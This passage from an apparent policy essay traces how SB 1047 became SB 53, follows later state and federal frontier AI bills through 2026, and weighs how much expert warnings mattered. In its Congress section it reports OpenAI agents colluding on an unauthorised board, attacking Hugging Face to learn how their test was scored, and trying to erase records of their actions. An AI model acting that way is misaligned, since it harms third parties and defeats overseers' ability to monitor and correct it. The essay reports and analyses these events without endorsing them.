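After the Senate's vote, whether the bill became law depended on Newsom. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged him to sign it. Two weeks later, more than 120 actors, writers and directors, including Jane Fonda, Mark Ruffalo, Shonda Rhimes and J.J. Abrams, did the same in an open letter.

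Hollywood had influence with Newsom that month. On 17 September he went to the headquarters of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to sign two laws that protect performers from unauthorised digital copies of themselves. That day he also told a technology conference that he worried about SB 1047's effect on developers who publish their models openly. Actors had jobs at stake in the replica bills, a union to press for them and years of experience with contracts, whereas on catastrophic risk they were endorsing an argument that other people had made.

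Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces much of his message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where models were used, so a large system performing basic functions would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

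Parts of Newsom's reasoning resemble what Ng and LeCun had been arguing, but he would have heard the argument without them. The chamber of commerce had complained in its June letter to the committee that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Li, Ng and LeCun could, however, make the veto easier to defend. Siding with trade associations against Hinton and Bengio would have looked like giving in to business, but with Li also opposed to the bill, the veto could look like a choice between experts. This is an inference, since Newsom did not name any of them as the reason for his decision.

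California's legislature could have overridden the governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. That required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. The legislature did not hold an override vote, and it has not overridden a governor for more than four decades.

### How the veto led to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would consult Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), and Jennifer Tour Chayes (a dean at Berkeley). The three led a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Li, one of the most prominent opponents of SB 1047, therefore got a formal role in deciding what should replace it, a much larger role than any of the bill's famous supporters got.

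Readers can use the committee's analysis of SB 53 to trace particular recommendations into the law. The working group wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and compared nondisclosure to the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about smoking and cancer. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a model. The group recommended compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from others. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger, and lets members of the public report incidents too. The group also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that don't violate existing law,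 and SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic risk.

The final bill omitted other recommendations. Early versions of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, in line with the working group's emphasis on outside evaluation, but Wiener removed the requirement before the final votes. The group had also warned against using company size to decide which companies to cover, since a small firm could build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had. But SB 53 uses revenue as a criterion. Three trade associations quoted that warning to Wiener when they asked for further changes, so both sides cited Li's report.

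Several parts of SB 53 came from SB 1047 rather than from the experts, including whistleblower protections, CalCompute and a duty to publish redacted safety records. The working group probably helped mainly by identifying which of Wiener's ideas Newsom could accept and giving him a reason to accept them. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

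SB 53 also casts doubt on one of Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties apply only to large companies, so its scope is if anything narrower. The important differences are that SB 53 does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for the cheapest model covered. This suggests that Newsom cared more about the size of the burden on companies than about how many companies carried it.

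The final bill, SB 53, also had broader support than SB 1047. In June 2024 the committee listed 39 organisations in favour of SB 1047, 19 against and two opposed unless it was amended. In September 2025 it listed more than 50 in favour of SB 53, now including several child safety groups and the state's labour federation, with five against and four opposed unless amended. Some groups may not have updated their positions in time, and the 2024 list predates the most intense lobbying. Even so, formal opposition had fallen by more than half, and the SB 53 campaign had no celebrity letters comparable to those of the year before.

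*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented the law as good for the industry. *California's SB 53* (Future of Privacy Forum) describes the law as the first in any state aimed specifically at frontier AI and reports that Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states.

### Wiener and Bores as policy entrepreneurs

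Wiener was involved at every stage. He had a proposal ready from September 2023 until September 2025, as a policy entrepreneur must. He introduced SB 53 100 days after the veto, before the working group had reported, and the bill initially contained the least contentious parts of SB 1047. When the group published its report, which the governor himself had commissioned, Wiener could add its recommendations to a bill already moving through the legislature.

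Tech Policy Press also traces SB 53 back to SB 1047 and describes the "massive push back" from industry groups against the earlier bill. The defeat helped Wiener by showing him which provisions Governor Newsom would refuse and by leading Newsom to promise publicly that California would act. The famous supporters of SB 1047 deserve some credit for the promise, since a governor who vetoes an obscure bill doesn't need to say what he will do next. It is hard to tell how much credit, because Newsom had his own political reasons to look serious about AI.

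In New York the equivalent figure was Alex Bores, a Democratic state Assembly member with a master's degree in computer science who had worked as an engineer at the data company Palantir. He and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which Hinton and Bengio also supported. A sponsor with technical training needs less help from scientists than most sponsors do, because he can answer colleagues' questions himself.

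The version New York's legislature first passed was stricter than SB 53 in some respects. According to the California committee's comparison, it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. Hochul agreed to sign the act only with changes, which the legislature passed in early 2026. The changes cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and brought much of the text close to SB 53, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Her office described the act as building on California's framework.

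Hinton and Bengio supported the stricter version of the RAISE Act, and Hochul signed a milder one modelled on California's law. If their support made a difference, it was in helping the act pass, which Bores might have managed without them. The California law gave Hochul a text that another Democratic governor had already signed and that at least one large developer accepted. Borrowing between states probably explains RAISE's final contents better than anything a public figure said.

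Sponsors risk their own reputations on these bills and sometimes benefit. Wiener and Bores both went on to run for Congress, and a political group funded by technology investors spent heavily against Bores. Sponsors can also face opposition from outside the governor's office, as when the White House lobbied against Utah's HB 286 in 2026.

### Whether famous support saved any time

SB 813 is the best test of whether a sudden warning can speed up a bill, because its signing coincided with the largest such warning so far. The bill reached Newsom at 4 p.m. on 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Newsom signed it the next day. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, connected the signing with the news in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, saying that "just this week" people had learned that the most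 powerful AI systems posed real threats to humanity.

In the statement, McNerney used Coxon's warning to explain a decision that was already nearly complete. The legislature had passed SB 813 on 30 August, nine days before Coxon resigned, with an Assembly vote of 67 to 6, and Newsom had until 30 September to act on it. If the warning was the only reason he signed on the first full day after the resignation, it shortened a 586-day process by at most 21 days, or less than 4 per cent. Newsom may well have planned to sign the bill that week anyway, and Coxon had no influence on its text.

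The bill changed substantially over those 18 months. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, which also polls the public about AI, as the source of the bill, and describes a version that would have created a state AI standards and safety commission. The law McNerney's office announced instead sets up a voluntary system in which the Government Operations Agency oversees independent organisations that assess AI models. McNerney said the law carried out one of the main recommendations of the governor's panel. Li's panel thus influenced policy on outside evaluation a year after Wiener had dropped the audits from SB 53, although developers can still decline to be evaluated.

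Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, chairs the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which also analysed SB 1047 and SB 53. The committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill as addressing how the public can trust AI systems. Plural's *AB 1405* records that the Assembly passed it on 2 June 2025. A Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025, and LegiScan's *CA AB1405* (2025) still listed that as the latest action on 28 July 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* shows that it was law six weeks later. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency, so it complements SB 813.

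AB 1405 advanced in August 2026, before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have been the cause. The Hugging Face breach, which became public in July, is a plausible cause, since it made the case for outside checks easier to explain. Another is the legislative calendar, since August was the bill's last chance before the two-year session ended. Leaders also had a related bill to pair it with. SB 813 had already won a committee vote on 1 July, before the breach, so at least part of the package was advancing without it.

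Laws that put binding duties on frontier developers came still earlier. Newsom, Hochul and Illinois's governor had signed theirs before Coxon's thread and Amodei's September essay, so neither could have produced them. Older warnings had reached every state, including the many that passed no such law, so they don't explain on their own why these three acted.

In this small group of bills, support from famous people clearly affected publicity, but any effect on speed is hard to detect. SB 1047 became the best-known state AI bill in the country and drew more votes against it with each public fight. SB 53 took 30 days longer than SB 1047 from introduction to decision, almost entirely because Wiener introduced it earlier in the year, and it became law. The differences that mattered were that Wiener had removed the provisions the governor disliked and could point to experts the governor had chosen.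 A handful of bills is too few to prove that famous supporters have no effect on speed, and they could also help a bill in ways that dates do not record, such as by keeping it alive in committee.

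## Congress after the warnings of September 2026

When the warnings of September 2026 came, the three states had already passed their frontier AI laws, but Congress was still considering its own bills. Between June and the end of September, two members of the House released a draft law, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and others called for AI development to slow down. Nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the warnings, but nearly all the events have exact dates, which rule out some explanations of what it did.

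By 29 September, no frontier AI bill had reached a floor vote in either chamber.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on 16 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The AI Kill Switch Act also goes to committee in July |
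| 26 August | Independent researchers publish their investigation of the breach |
| Early September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence. Sponsors also announce a Stop Rogue AI Act |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 14 September | President Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
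| 15 September | Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal ask congressional leaders for a vote on their bill |
| 16 September | Hinton briefs members of Congress. Rand Paul blocks John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill |
| Later that week | The House leaves for a six-week recess |
| 23–24 September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |

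### A bill older than the breach

Obernolte, a California Republican, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, so, like Alex Bores in New York, he could answer technical questions himself. His 269-page draft with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, job training and safety rules for the largest models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a single bill on all this could have gone to eight committees, so the two split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

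The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published the day the bill was introduced, described it as drawn from the earlier draft. As Saxena describes the bill, developers of frontier models would have to tell the public about those models, set out how they intend to control severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent verification organisations check their work. They could keep sensitive material from the public but would have to give the regulator unredacted copies, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). For three years the bill would override state laws on how companies develop AI. Trahan's office said this would affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

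Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said one reason for the bill was to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The legislators who passed those state laws may therefore have done more than any scientist to bring about the federal bill, though they were not seeking preemption.

The draft appeared more than five weeks before the breach and 100 days before Amodei's essay, so neither can explain the bill's basic design. The breach could have sped up the bill's introduction on 23 July, since OpenAI had identified its agents only three days earlier. But the rest of the package was going through committee that month, and the bill may simply have been ready.

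The AI Kill Switch Act relates more closely to the breach. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, wanted powerful frontier models to have a shutdown mechanism that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use.

### The breach as a focusing event

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, described the breach on 26 August in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills, supposedly in isolation from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. NDTV Profit (2026) adds that the agents tried to erase records of their actions.

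The breach meets much of Thomas Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, because it was sudden and revealed the possibility of much greater harm. It fits the rest less well. Most voters had probably never heard of the company that was breached, and the news came out in stages over six weeks, so policymakers and the public did not learn of it all at once.

The cosponsor list of the FRONTIER Act, the main House safety bill, is a rough measure of how the breach affected Congress. All five cosponsors signed on 23 July, the day the bill was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed only those five on 9 September, nearly seven weeks later. The House is normally away for most of August, which explains part of this, but members eager to be seen acting could have signed on before or after the break.

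By mid-September the breach had become a standard argument for legislation. Hawley and Blumenthal used it in their letter to congressional leaders, and Lieu called it a science-fiction scenario that had really happened. The delay suggests that the event needed people to interpret it, as Hinton did after his briefing when he called it a "little Chernobyl". The comparison is a stretch if it refers to the damage, since Chernobyl killed people and contaminated a region. Seoul Shinmun's *‘AI 대부들’ 잇단 경고…힌턴 “1년 안에 안전장치 마련해야* (2026) takes him to mean that systems designed to stay under control had started to behave in ways nobody expected, which is a reasonable reading. Few people other than Hinton could have got the phrase into newspapers around the world.

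### Amodei's essay and the answers to it

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026) reports that the 3,800-word essay argued that recent cyberattacks by AI models had made it necessary to improve their capabilities more slowly. ANI, an Indian news agency, summarised his plan in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

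These steps ask more of companies than of Congress, although The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) notes that joint work on safety standards might need an antitrust exemption. People with opposite aims could therefore use the essay. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said on Monday that Congress should act immediately, in line with what "leading AI voices" were saying. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, also took the company heads at their word. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said on Tuesday, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, adding that they did not need the government to tell them to.

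Altman and Amodei agreed about the danger of AI but did not give senators a common position on legislation. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee on an AI bill. Anthropic was sceptical of the talks, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who saw a risk that the industry would end up policing itself.

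Politicians who shared the alarm also disagreed about the remedy, which a bill has to specify. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spoke one after the other at a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) puts the audience at nearly 300. The two men proposed nearly opposite remedies. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*, capital markets.

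Trump replied to the warnings on 14 September. In one post, which Solender's Axios report reproduces, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He wrote that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history. In another post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

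Johnson opposed an emergency session to regulate AI before these posts appeared, so they probably weren't what stopped the House. He had told CNN the day before that such a session would mean losing the race with China. The posts may have had more effect on Republicans who had not made up their minds. Republican senators met for their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that several said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", but he was retiring and had little to fear from Trump. Even he wanted regulation to start with the industry.

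### What the leaders did

Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" AI company heads to the White House, possibly within a week. He did not bring a frontier AI bill to the floor before the recess. The AI-related measure the House scheduled for that week was the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Scripps News describes as strongly encouraging utility boards to keep the costs of data centres off the bills of people living nearby. Polls on voters' priorities would lead one to expect this focus on electricity prices, even after two months of news about rogue agents.

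Jeffries spoke more urgently but had no control over the schedule. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported on 14 September that some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. Two days later 107 Democrats, about half of the party's House members, asked him to cancel the recess and hold a vote. Their request is the best numerical evidence that the warnings created a sense of urgency. But the signatories risked little, since they could be fairly sure that Johnson would refuse, and they left open which bill they wanted to vote on. Jeffries pointed to Trahan's work as an example of his party's efforts, although some Democrats disliked her bill because it would override state laws.

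Democrats also had a reason to wait. An NPR report carried by WYSO said they appeared ready to do so because they expected to control one or both chambers from January. They won both (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A party that expects more power in four months has little incentive to compromise now, however worried its members are.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, probably the bipartisan one that Gold had said might appear that week. They still had not released it on 15 September, when Thune said he would see whether it got "any traction". Later that week he blamed Democrats for the delay and accused them of politicising the issue. According to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), he told Fox News that the Commerce Committee had approved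 an earlier version in 2024 and that an updated text was available.

The missed date suggests that the warnings did not speed up legislation. If Coxon or Amodei had won the bill new support, it should have appeared on time. The warnings may even have slowed the bill by leading Democrats to demand more than they would have accepted in August. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was asking for independent testing and "real safeguards". But the evidence for this is thin, because Cantwell had opposed a light-touch approach before and Thune had an obvious interest in blaming the other party.

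Hawley and Blumenthal asked their leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI models. They wrote that "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the damage such agents could do, and that the industry's own evaluations were not enough. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration already did some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

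The two senators' commitment dated from their 2023 framework. At a hearing in September 2024, Blumenthal recalled Altman describing his technology and promising safeguards in Blumenthal's office. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) provides the transcript. If any company head influenced this bill, it was Altman, in 2023. By September 2026 the two senators needed a reason to hold a vote that month, and the incidents provided one.

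### Hinton's briefing

The briefing on 16 September has the best-documented link to an individual's warning. By 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Sanders had invited his fellow senators by letter. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reports that he cited Coxon's post in the letter and said Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions". The speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the breach.

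Coxon gave Sanders an occasion to hold the briefing but cannot have changed his mind, because Sanders had held a similar event in the Capitol on 29 April, before the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a 75-minute livestreamed panel with Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts. All four said that Hinton's estimate of the risk of human extinction was not overstated. At the event, Sanders complained that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the threat. In August he publicly urged the companies to pause, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development*.

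The September briefing was more clearly directed at his colleagues. Senators and House members attended, including Elizabeth Warren and Lieu. HuffPost Greece's *Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there. Since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, an audience with one Republican senator could not have supplied enough votes to pass them, even if Hinton had convinced everyone in the room. More than 60 senators attended the first forum that Chuck Schumer hosted as majority leader in 2023, where the guests were company heads.

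Because this was a private briefing rather than a hearing, there was no transcript or sworn testimony, and the public knows only what people told reporters afterwards. Asked how long Congress had to put safeguards in place, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He said researchers had once expected superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, but many now expected it within a few. He added that AI was already designing better AI and would get out of control unless somebody acted. According to Seoul Shinmun, Yoshua Bengio had given a similar warning in an interview the day before and called for international safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

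Hinton's deadline was easy to report, but it put little pressure on the sitting Congress. A lawmaker who believed him could still conclude there was time to wait for the election and start again in January.

Members who spoke after the briefing sounded alarmed. Warren said that time had almost run out to gain real control over AI agents that were beginning to copy themselves. Kennedy warned that AI could stop being a tool and become an independent species. Sanders said he thought members increasingly felt that they had to deal with the issue, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, though this was to be expected from the host. None of the reported remarks came from a member who had opposed regulation before the briefing and supported it afterwards.

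### Kennedy's request

That evening Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to be able to shut it down. The company would decide when to do so, which is the main difference from the bill by Lieu and Moran.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to block the request. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another reason for delay. In *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*, Touchberry (2026) called the episode the latest example of Congress trying and failing to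 advance AI legislation.

Kennedy had planned the request before he heard Hinton speak, although he made it only hours after Hinton's briefing. He gave an interview about the bill on Tuesday, and The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* had already reported that he hoped to pass it on Wednesday. HuffPost Greece reported that Hinton himself had asked the Senate to pass the bill, but only a senator can make that request.

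Hinton had not asked for a kill switch either. He told CNN that week that one would not work in the long run, The News International reports. So the frontier AI bill that came closest to passing either chamber in September contained a measure that Hinton thought inadequate. Kennedy did share Hinton's concern about AI systems improving themselves, and he may have got it from years of warnings by scientists. That gradual influence is more plausible than the immediate influence that the timing on 16 September suggests.

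Kennedy had said on Tuesday that the bill would get nowhere, and he told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI. His request put the subject on the Senate floor for a few minutes and made Paul explain his opposition in public, but it did not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

### What the warnings added

The figures who spoke in September did not write the federal bills or obviously persuade the bills' sponsors. Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu, Sanders and Obernolte had all committed themselves to legislation before Coxon resigned, and Casar had already announced his bill with Sanders. MeriTalk reports that at a conference on 16 September, Casar argued that if the company heads Altman and Amodei signed statements comparing AI's dangers to nuclear weapons, the country needed the kind of federal agency it had for those weapons. It also reports that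 he was still promising the bill's text "very shortly". He and Sanders could have altered details of the text in response to the warnings, but they had already planned the ban and the new department.

The warnings did bring press coverage to bills that had received little. Solender wrote that they had "breathed new life" into existing proposals, citing the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill as examples. This is a well-placed reporter's judgement, and it is consistent with how coverage of Coxon led readers to bills that other people had written. That week, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on a federal framework. Lieu was privately asking Democratic leaders to create a select committee on AI if they won the House. A committee could matter more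 than any speech made in September, because a surge of attention tends to have lasting effects when it leads to a new organisation.

Support for the FRONTIER Act is harder to assess. LegiScan's list of 9 September came a day after Coxon's resignation and three days before Amodei's essay, so it can't show whether either of them won over new cosponsors. Congress records the date each cosponsor signs on, so comparing the weeks before and after 12 September would be a fairer test of the essay than the absence of a floor vote. The bill was still waiting for its first hearing and would not have reached the floor within ten days anyway.

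The calendar was itself a serious obstacle. Coxon resigned about ten days before the House left for its recess. In Signé's terms, the warnings may have opened an agenda window just as the decision window closed. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said Congress could combine the pieces of his package for a vote in December. But Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the bill, said a bill of that size needed work and might have to wait until 2027. He said he did not want to rush it through between the election and the new Congress.

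Timing only partly explains the delay, though. Johnson and Guthrie thought American limits would help China, and Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal that was close to a vote. Those reasons would also have applied in a longer session. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argued that Congress was repeating what it had done with social media, waiting for documented harm before it acted. By September it had a documented case at Hugging Face and still had not acted.

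### An accord instead of a law

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The companies signed voluntarily, and nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

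There is better evidence that public figures influenced this agreement than that they influenced any of the bills. Fifteen days earlier, Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax and said that AI needed no guardrails except himself. The agreement's external auditor also resembles the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed on 12 September and that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to accept. Amodei and Altman could commit their companies without persuading 60 senators.

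Other explanations fit the same facts. The FRONTIER Act already included outside audits, and Liccardo said both the large developers and safety advocates supported them before the accord existed. Johnson had announced the White House meeting three days after the essay, when he and Trump were under pressure from the breach, the resignations and the coming election. The accord's form was also much closer to Johnson's position than to Amodei's. Johnson had said the companies could police themselves, and the accord left them to do so. Republican leaders could also point to the accord when Democrats asked why Congress had not passed a law.

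## How warnings are resisted or discounted

By the end of September 2026, a Nobel laureate, the heads of several AI companies and some of their former employees had warned Congress about advanced AI, but Congress had not passed a frontier AI law. The recess and the coming election explain part of this, but opponents of regulation could also counter the warnings by citing an equally eminent scientist who disagreed or by questioning the speaker's motives. Opponents in office could stop a bill without answering the warnings, and party loyalty affected who was willing to listen.

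### Scientists with the same prize

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about the technology, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He told her that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had done exactly what OpenAI asked of them, inside badly designed test environments, and that companies could easily prevent such incidents. On 12 October he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. According to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), he argued that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software, and that it improves too gradually for a system with superhuman powers to appear suddenly.

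Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have disagreed publicly with Yann LeCun since 2023. That June, Bengio and Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought so beforehand, and the debate moved only a few per cent of them towards LeCun's side. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary by a writer who agreed with Bengio, lists five ways the two sides talked past each other. VentureBeat reported that by that autumn Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng were disputing one another's posts online.

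A legislator who dislikes a bill can cite LeCun, much as Nancy Pelosi cited Fei-Fei Li against SB 1047, without having to work out which expert is right. Critics then find it hard to accuse the legislator of ignoring the science.

Disagreement between experts also affects what the public believes. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with just over 100 people each. Participants read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and another expert called it debatable. They rated the scientist's trustworthiness 0.5 to 0.7 points lower on a 0-to-10 scale, and believed the claim less, when the critic worked in the scientist's own field than when the critic came from a different one. Whether the critic had a financial or personal stake affected belief in the claim only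 among the students in the first experiment. In the third, readers trusted a critic with a stake less, but on average this did not make them believe the scientist more.

If people judge warnings about AI in the same way, LeCun is an especially damaging critic because he works in the same field as Hinton. He also has commercial interests, since he now runs AMI Labs, a start-up he founded after leaving Meta. Pointing this out might damage LeCun's credibility without doing much for Hinton's. But the articles in those experiments dealt with neutral subjects, such as how high birds fly on moonlit nights, and people may react differently to a claim that could frighten them. Each article also included a critic, so the experiments cannot show how much readers would have trusted a scientist whom nobody contradicted. A survey experiment in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support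 for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) came closer to lawmaking by measuring support for policy. Even modest scientific dissent reduced public support for environmental policy.

One reply is that LeCun's lack of concern is unusual among researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts divided into those who saw AI as a tool that humans can control and those who saw it as an agent that humans may be unable to control. In a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a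 former president of the field's main scientific association, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many questions took the "doomer" view for granted.

Surveys that ask experts what worries them most give Hinton less support. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers this as an open question, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that they generally did not name an existential threat. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of risk that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 per cent and dangerous capabilities with 21.6 per cent. Researchers therefore seem to disagree more about which risks come first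 than about whether serious ones exist. A lawmaker who presents either Hinton's estimate or LeCun's "zero concerns" as the view of the field is misleading people.

Supporters of a frontier AI bill can answer LeCun without showing that Hinton is right about extinction. LeCun blames the Hugging Face breach on poor supervision and leaky test environments, and says that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. If he is right, that is a reason to require incident reports and outside checks. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building a jet, but aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell one. LeCun would rather regulate uses of AI than its development, so he would probably reject these requirements, but a senator could support them because of LeCun's account of the breach.

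### Who gains from a warning

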